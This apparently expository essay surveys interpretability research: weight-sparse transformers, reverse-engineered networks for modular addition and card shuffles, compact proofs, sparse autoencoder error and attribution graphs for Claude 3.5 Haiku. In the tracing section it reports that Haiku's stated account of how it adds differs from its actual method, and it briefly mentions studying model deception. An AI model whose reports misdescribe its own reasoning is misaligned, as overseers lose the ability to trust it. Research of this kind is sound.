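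The main text does not mention Clune's 2017 conjecture, and nothing in it shows that he has changed his mind. The results are compatible with the conjecture, since some part of intelligence might resist explanation however a system acquired it. But they show, for one small task, that a network's abilities don't determine how much of the network people can explain.

Kumar and colleagues call their pictures a metaphor for a large model, and they support the comparison with odd failures in such models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025 ChatGPT's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These failures suggest that the models had separate procedures for what should have been one skill, but they are weak evidence about the models' internals, because a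 model may have seen far more human hands than ape hands. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether it had learned a single procedure for addition or just covered more cases.

### Rewarding regularity

Picbreeder can't replace ordinary training, because nobody can use it to produce a particular picture, let alone a working translator. In a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of Clune's co-authors, tried to get similar order from gradient descent. They added a second network to compress the activations of the first. In one version, it had to compress a neuron's picture of 65,536 points into two numbers and then rebuild it. The rebuilding error served as $C$, so the first network had to draw a butterfly while keeping its neurons' pictures easy to compress.

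In the successful runs, those pictures were visibly more regular than after ordinary training. Results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that only an open-ended search can find orderly networks.

Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to do division in arithmetic that wraps round at 97. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible problems. With a standard penalty on large weights, a typical run took 98,000 steps to get 99% of the unseen problems right. With the best version of the new penalty added, it took 8,000. Each step takes more computation, because the new penalty requires training a second network, and when the researchers removed the standard penalty, one version of the new penalty succeeded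 in only one run out of eight. But here encouraging regularity helped the network to generalise rather than making it worse.

Activations can be regular without being understandable to people. Kumar and colleagues warn that the most compressed network for a skull might lack separate controls for the jaw and the eyes. The speed-up shows that the penalty helps learning, but it doesn't show that anyone can explain the result.

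### Language models with most of their connections missing

OpenAI has tried a more direct measure of disorder, the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every part of the model to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

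To measure clarity, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with an error of at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze every component outside the circuit at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights connecting its parts. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

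Some of these circuits are small enough to describe in a few sentences. In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another registers which kind. A later component uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the text should end.

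A more demanding test involved lists inside lists, where the model has to close either one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues worked out that the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, which implied that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Very long lists did cause the mistake, in the whole model as well as the extracted circuit, and also in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a surprising failure on new inputs is a much harder test of an explanation than whether it looks sensible.

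However, these are favourable cases. The researchers chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. Even among these, the circuit for brackets has many more connections to the rest of the network than the one for quotation marks.

Later work found a flaw in the method for extracting circuits. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method still found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned this rule. The method can evidently assemble a circuit from parts that the model uses for something else. In some circuits for real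 tasks, components also played different roles than in the full model.

Drori blames the extraction method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. He also switched off components completely instead of freezing them at their average, and he thinks the original procedure might have given more faithful but much larger circuits. His objection weakens the explanation of the bracket task less, because Gao and colleagues confirmed that explanation's prediction on the full model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers evidence that doesn't depend on extracting circuits in this way. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can each be explained on its own, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

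### What clarity costs

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Leo Gao, who led the work, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method "comes at a terrible cost". He and his colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most advanced ones. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes the method as expensive and hard to extend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing clarity.

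This is the main objection to the approach. If a clear model is always much weaker than an opaque one that costs the same, companies that compete on ability will keep building opaque ones, and the strongest systems will remain inscrutable to people in practice. Rudin's evidence that clear models often perform as well as opaque ones comes from a different kind of problem. The division experiment suggests that order can help a transformer learn, but the task had fewer than 10,000 possible questions.

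Sparse training is very inefficient, but that doesn't show that strong, interpretable models are impossible. Gao and colleagues found that when they made a sparse model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. They also see room to make the training more efficient. Kumar and colleagues expect a model that handles one idea in many separate pieces to be worse at extending it to unfamiliar cases. If they are right, developers of the strongest systems would benefit from more orderly networks even if they didn't care about interpretability. So far, though, ordinary training has kept producing stronger models whether or not their internal structure is orderly.

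Another reply is to use clear models to understand opaque ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect. They suggest building such sparse models to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, where a full account of the ordinary model would take too many resources. Ordinary models may also be less disorderly than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that certain neurons in ordinary models provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

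None of these replies helps if the complexity comes from the task. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Penalizing disorder would then make a model worse at the task without making it any clearer. This might happen with a network that plays Go, if good play depends on a vast number of small rules. Sparse training could help show where the complexity comes from. If a sparse model someday matched a strong ordinary one and its circuits were still enormous, that would be evidence that the task was the cause, whereas small circuits would mean the cause was ordinary training.

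## Small networks that have been reverse-engineered

Gao and colleagues got small circuits by forcing nearly all of a model's weights to zero. Researchers have also found readable algorithms in networks trained with no constraint stronger than a common penalty on large weights. These networks are tiny and their tasks are purely mathematical, but researchers have almost fully explained a few of them.

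### Addition on a clock

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts four hours ends at 2, because the hours start again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. It started to generalise only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, and its accuracy on the remaining sums then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

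Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and activations what the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, as a clock face does. For a modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the number $a$ gets the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$. The first weights convert the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle of the network combines these using identities from school trigonometry:

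$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last weights then give every candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the $c$ at the same place on the clock as $a+b$ gets the highest score.

On a clock with five hours and a frequency of 1, each hour is 72°. For $a=3$ and $b=4$, the angles are 216° and 288°. They add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°.

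| Answer $c$ | Angle of $c$ | Difference from 144° | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 144° | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 216° | −72° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 288° | −144° | −0.81 |

The network would answer 2, which is right, since 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 is two more than 5.

On a clock with 113 hours, a single frequency of 1 would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its neighbours, which would score 0.998. A higher frequency gives a sharper peak, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it also produces peaks at wrong answers. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

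### Removing parts of the network

The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. A close fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues removed them from the scores one at a time. Each removal made the error much larger, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%, which means the rest of the scores had been making the network slightly worse.

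They ran similar tests inside the network. Its middle layer has 512 neurons, and 433 of them closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the error by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The researchers also identified ten patterns of activation, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that the last weights act on. Keeping only these ten patterns halved the error, and removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

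The explanation also accounted for the network's late improvement on unseen sums. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues saw that the network built its algorithm gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while its answers to unseen sums remained poor. Those answers improved only after the penalty on large weights had begun to remove the memorised sums. Without this penalty or a similar restraint, the networks never generalised on this task.

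The network has more than 220,000 weights, but a few lines are enough to explain how it works. The explanation matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and it gives the right answer for sums that the network never saw in training. It is nearly complete, with a precision of about 95%. This is strong evidence that training can produce networks that work for reasons people can describe.

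### A second algorithm for the same sums

Another complication is that nearly identical networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The Clock multiplies using attention, the mechanism by which a transformer adjusts how much information it takes from each part of its input. A transformer trained with its attention held constant learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

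The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it uses the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 5 add to 6, and so do 2 and 4. In both cases the midpoint lies on the line from the centre towards 3. The numbers 8 and 10 add to 18, which is also 6 on a clock, and their midpoint lies on the same line extended the other way, towards 9. Every answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer just by identifying which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

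This method fails when the inputs are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the scores has an extra factor that captures the problem:

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The factor shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite positions, so no answer stands out there. Using several circles at different frequencies compensates for this, since inputs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

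Both networks were perfectly accurate, so anyone who assumed that the published explanation applied to the second network would have predicted all its answers correctly but misunderstood how it computed them.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with different widths, depths and amounts of attention. Among the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, which the researchers left for future study. So most networks in the same family as the best-known fully explained network had no explanation at the time.

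Even in the networks that had been explained, the middle layer was only partly understood. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had shown what the layer computes but not how its neurons, which can only add up inputs and set negative totals to zero, compute it. Zhong and colleagues had described the layer in one kind of network by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. The 2024 paper explains the computation by treating the neurons as doing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips.

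Later work also found that these networks have more in common than the split between Clock and Pizza suggested. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows when remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced values, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, one that generates images of the answer, also relies on periodic features and the same trigonometric identities.

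### Two explanations of the same network

Two teams reached incompatible explanations of networks trained on card shuffles, where, unlike in clock addition, order matters. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two of these rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing them in succession. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements, together with this way of combining them, the group $S_5$. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which extends the task to more complicated combinations, notes that the test pairs are new pairings of rearrangements the network has already seen. A network can therefore generalise only by learning the rule.

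Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks by matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement $a$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Such an assignment is a *representation*. On this account the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

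$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ exactly matches the combined effect of $a$ and $b$. For clock addition the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

The evidence looked strong. In the most closely studied network, scores calculated from two representations explained 85% of the variation, and discarding the rest reduced the error by 70%. Networks that started from different random weights often used different representations, but they all seemed to follow the same general method.

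Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. On their account, most neurons check simple facts about where cards go. Suppose a neuron checks whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. The earlier shuffle moves that card to some place $j$, and the later shuffle fills place 1 with the card from some place $j'$, so the card ends up in place 1 exactly when $j = j'$. For $j$ from 1 to 5, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and for $j'$ it receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two numbers sum to zero only when the places match.

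When the total is positive, the neuron becomes active and the network lowers the scores of all rearrangements that move a card from place 5 to place 1. Negative totals also mean that the places don't match, but the neuron's fixed rule turns them into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. With 25 such facts, the network can identify any rearrangement by elimination. The rearrangements that share such a fact form a *coset*.

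Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six. In over 99% of the neurons, the inputs clustered by coset to some degree, mostly very tightly. The researchers also predicted that reversing the signs of the numbers from one shuffle would stop them cancelling those from the other, and accuracy fell to zero. They predicted that reversing the signs for both shuffles would make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They expected an improvement from replacing the neurons' rule with one that keeps the size of negative totals, because each neuron would then detect every mismatch, and the error did fall. They concluded that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

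In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. In a network trained on rearrangements of four items, they found weights that form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Multiplying by a matrix can turn or reflect the tetrahedron, and each such move rearranges its four corners. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed the matrices, and Stander and colleagues had noticed which corner goes where. For five items, the shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions.

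Chughtai and colleagues had also not explained how the neurons could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not pinned down the output weights. Many different weights would fit the latter account, including some that would make the network perform badly. Wu and colleagues propose that the network has one or more neurons for every pair of corners. This explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, networks learn one representation by four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs a shape with only five corners, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten corners and 100 neurons.

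### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation by removing or altering parts of a network. Wu and colleagues applied the same interventions to a network that could not fit the explanation, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test.

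They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) for proving that a network answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly. Running every input would prove this without any understanding of the network, but it takes a long time. A correct explanation of how the network works allows shortcuts. If the network ignores the order of its inputs, for example, the proof doesn't have to check each order separately. The proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete, so a better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

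Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs on average. They do it by paying about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, and then copying whatever receives the most attention. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the pattern:

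| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also simplify how attention and copying combine | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Also replace parts of the network by simple approximations | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | $2^{13}$ |

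The last column shows how many values someone would still have to find by observation even if the explanation were entirely correct. A modest understanding of the network made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Still shorter proofs lowered it far more, although the networks' actual accuracy had not changed. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely, which suggests that the method responds to how faithful an explanation is.

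Gross and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to what they call structureless noise. The attention pattern is extremely regular, with a main component about 600 times stronger than the next. But several weight matrices combine to produce it, and each differs slightly from its own simple approximation. The combined error is small, but proving this without multiplying out the matrices requires knowing why the separate errors don't reinforce each other. Otherwise, the proof has to allow for all of them doing so, which makes the bound on the error too large to guarantee anything.

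For example, 100 errors of 0.01 each add up to 1 if they all point the same way, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. Ruling out the first case requires either adding up the errors or finding a pattern in their signs, and random signs have no pattern. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, humanly understandable explanation of why the total of such errors stays small.

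Researchers have measured this unexplained remainder, and it may be permanent, but it isn't obviously a failure to understand the algorithm. Someone who knows that a network attends to the largest number and copies it has explained the answer in the ordinary sense, even if small random deviations have no explanation of their own. Proofs are a demanding standard because they have to rule out bad luck. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about what errors typically do. This is close to the approach of the Alignment Research Center, which funded their project.

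Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles. Running every input took 2.2 seconds on average, and the proof from their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. This proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. The researchers warn that this doesn't refute the coset explanation, because they may have been needlessly pessimistic when turning it into a proof.

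When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which the proof had failed, they found that many lacked part of the proposed structure. Some, for instance, had no neurons for certain pairs of corners. All of these networks had the properties that the two earlier teams reported, so the earlier tests would not have exposed the difference. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation that traces causes through a network, although the worked examples so far are small.

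### Tasks whose mathematics people already knew

These cases refute the claim that trained networks are always inscrutable to people. People found trigonometry in the network that adds modulo 113, although nobody had programmed it in. The cases also support the optimists' argument that reliable success on new inputs has a cause in the network's structure. They provide much less evidence about how often people could find that cause in networks that do other things.

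The tasks were unusually favourable for reverse-engineering. A single short rule determines every right answer, so the network has no separate facts to store. Researchers could check every possible input. Mathematicians had also spent generations developing the theory of waves and of groups before anyone looked for either in a network. Stander and colleagues list most of these advantages and still found the work hard. The researchers were in a better position than a neuroscientist studying Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, because they already knew what an adder might look like.

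A recent case shows how much depends on that knowledge. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime number had found that they used nearly all frequencies instead of a few, which suggested an algorithm much less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this result came from the method of analysis. With a prime modulus, every number except zero is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. To multiply 3 by 4, write them as $2^3$ and $2^2$ and add the exponents to get $2^5$. Because the powers repeat every four steps, this equals $2^1$, or 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. The paper relabels the numbers by their exponents and finds that a network trained to multiply modulo 113 uses a few frequencies and does clock addition on the exponents.

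Optimists can fairly take this as a warning against calling a network inscrutable because its activations look disorderly. But the solution required mathematics that people already had, and nobody has a comparable theory of faces or good prose. If a network that recognises faces looks disorderly under every analysis researchers try, they cannot yet tell whether they are missing the right description or whether no short one exists.

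Clune's conjecture could also still be true. Someone who shares it could say that arithmetic is the part of intelligence that people should be able to explain rationally, and that the instinctual part lies in skills people have never had rules for. Testing this requires studying networks that have such skills, and the most studied of these are language models.

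## How much of a large language model has been explained

Researchers have explained some of what language models do and can roughly estimate how much remains unexplained. Each gap may exist because their tools are poor or because there is no simpler explanation to find.

### What a sparse autoencoder misses

When a sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations $\mathbf{x}$, it leaves an error $\mathbf{e}$, which researchers usually measure as the *fraction of variance unexplained*:

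$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many words of text, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of a list of numbers. A perfect autoencoder scores 0, and one that always outputs the average activation scores 1.

A score near 0 doesn't always mean a good reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on ten language models and found that in most of them over 90% of the variance lay along a single direction. It comes from a few enormous activations that can be much the same whatever the text is about. Autoencoders reproduce this direction almost perfectly, which improves their scores even if they do badly on everything else. If $w$ is the direction's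 share of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU} \approx (1-w) \times \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, $w$ was 99.888%. The autoencoder left 33% of the remaining 0.112% unexplained, but that was only about 0.04% of the total variance, so by the usual measure it had explained 99.96%.

Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In Qwen, this cut the unexplained share outside that direction from 33% to 22%, so about a third of it had come from the method. In the other models they tested, the same change reduced the unexplained share by less than a twentieth. The usual score is also less misleading for some published autoencoders. The error outside the dominant direction is nearly the same as the overall error for those that OpenAI trained on GPT-2, but it is typically about twice the overall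 error for Gemma Scope 2, a collection that Google released in 2025.

Features can reproduce a model's activations without meaning anything to people, so even a genuine score of 0 would not mean that anyone understood the activations. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore recommends separately judging how well the features reconstruct the activations, whether they distinguish meanings, and how much the model's predictions suffer when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

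### Error that more features do not remove

An autoencoder may leave an error simply because it has too few features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to recognise this kind of error. Suppose an autoencoder has no feature for French towns. The pattern for French towns is still in the model's activations, so a linear map, which only multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds up the results, could read how strong the pattern is and put it back. The researchers fitted the best such map $B$ and used it to split the error in two:

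$$\mathbf{e} = B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar formula usually predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size.

Predicting an error does not explain it, however. For the larger Gemma model, $B$ is a table of 3,584 by 3,584 numbers, almost 13 million in all, and nobody has said what they mean. Separating the predictable part of the error from the remainder $\mathbf{r}$ is useful because the two behave differently as autoencoders grow. When the number of available features rose from about 16,000 to about a million, with roughly the same number active at once, the predictable part shrank. The remainder stayed about the same in the middle layers and fell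 somewhat in other layers, where the researchers had fewer autoencoders to compare.

Engels and colleagues suspected that $\mathbf{r}$ contains few of the ordinary features that a larger autoencoder would eventually learn. They trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The autoencoder trained on $\mathbf{r}$ left 59% unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are modest. A more careful search for the best features to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left $\mathbf{r}$ almost unchanged.

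The model's predictions depend partly on $\mathbf{r}$. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The researchers could also predict 4% to 14% of $\mathbf{r}$ from the autoencoders for earlier components of the model, which suggests that at least a little of it has traceable causes.

### Flat features and curved activations

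Part of what remains unexplained may persist because activations vary along curved surfaces, while an autoencoder reconstructs them from straight directions. Similarly, smaller flat tiles fit a globe better than large ones, but each still departs slightly from the surface.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this idea on 844 autoencoders that Google had released for the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For a fixed number of active features, they described the error by a formula that OpenAI researchers had first fitted to one layer of a GPT-4 model:

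$$L(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha} + B$$

Here $n$ is the number of features available, $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls as $n$ grows, and $B$ is now the error that remains however large $n$ gets. The OpenAI researchers had found an $\alpha$ of about 0.18. At that rate, halving the part of the error above $B$ takes about 46 times as many features.

In the larger Gemma model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the differences between layers in how fast the error fell. Curvature changes with depth, so depth might have been the real cause. But Zaher and colleagues found that measurements of shape predicted the results for held-out blocks of layers better than formulas based on depth alone.

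They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial shapes whose curvature they had chosen. The autoencoders reproduced flat shapes essentially perfectly. On curved shapes, some error remained with the largest number of features, and curvature was the best predictor of that error. In the Gemma models, the researchers could estimate the error floor at only six layers, and they leave open whether it would remain with an unlimited number of features.

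If curvature causes the remainder, then the remainder reflects a real property of the activations, but the activations may still have a simpler description. Flat tiles fit a globe badly, for example, but its surface is easy to describe as all the points at the same distance from its centre. The network that adds on a 113-hour clock also arranges numbers in circles, and people understood it once they described those circles with trigonometry.

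### Larger models, larger remainders?

The figures allow a rough comparison of model sizes, although Delisle and Tan were not testing the effect of size. The first percentage column gives the usual score, and the other two give the share unexplained outside the dominant direction, before and after their repair.

| Model | Usual score | Outside the dominant direction | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
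| Pythia, 70 million weights | 2.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 1.0% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.9% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The unexplained share more than doubles from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, but it hardly changes between the two Gemma models. The rise in Pythia is weak evidence that large models are harder to explain, because every autoencoder could use only 64 features at a time. Those 64 features had to reconstruct 512 activations at the layer studied in the smallest Pythia model and 4,096 in the largest.

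In GPT-2, using more features left less unexplained. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered the unexplained share from 18% to 11%, and doubling the number of available features, with 64 active, lowered it from 15% to 13%. Larger models seem to spread their activity over more directions, since a standard statistical method limited to 64 directions left 34% unexplained in the smallest Pythia model and 74% in the largest. The explanation of a larger model would then have to be longer, but each piece might still be readable.

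### Tracing one answer

Autoencoder scores measure how well features reproduce activations, not how the features produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps behind individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers used a *replacement model*, a more readable approximation of the original. They trained a network with 30 million features to stand in for the layers of neurons, which process the information that attention brings to each word. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls this network a "cross-layer transcoder". The network doesn't match the neurons' output exactly, so for each prompt they added *error nodes* to make up the difference. They copied the attention patterns from Haiku without trying to explain them.

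The researchers then took one output word and calculated which features had contributed to it, which earlier features had contributed to those, and so on back to the prompt. The result is an *attribution graph*. They removed the weaker contributions and grouped features with related meanings by hand until a person could follow the graph.

In one example, Haiku had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model was using a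 shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement about one model, and it does not measure how much of the model they understood. They chose their published examples from the successes. In one, they found that Haiku adds numbers by a method that differs from the one in Haiku's own explanation. They say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

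The error nodes have no interpretation, so they can hide an important step. Because each graph takes the attention patterns as given, it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Each graph also covers only one prompt. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an idea of how much a simplified diagram omits. For two circuits about capitals in a small Gemma model, the diagrams scored 0.53 on average for "replacement", which is roughly the share of the influence from prompt to answer that runs through the chosen features. Nearly half of the influence therefore ran outside the diagrams, even though the questions were very simple. The diagrams scored 0.83 for "completeness", which is roughly the share of the inputs to those features that the diagram includes.

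A study of rhyming poems shows how hard these gaps are to interpret. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began a line that ended in "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell whether the replacement model lacked the right features or Haiku had not planned the rhyme.

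The researchers' broader conclusion favours the view that models are complicated in themselves. They write that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. But they acknowledge that a graph can split one mechanism among many similar features, which may be why it is large. They also found some order that seemed to increase with ability. Features that work the same way across several languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

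More recently, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, searched for the part of a model's calculation, at a given size, that best approximates its full output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next words. This may make those predictions easier to explain, but a small part of a calculation can still be unreadable, and the less likely words may matter too.

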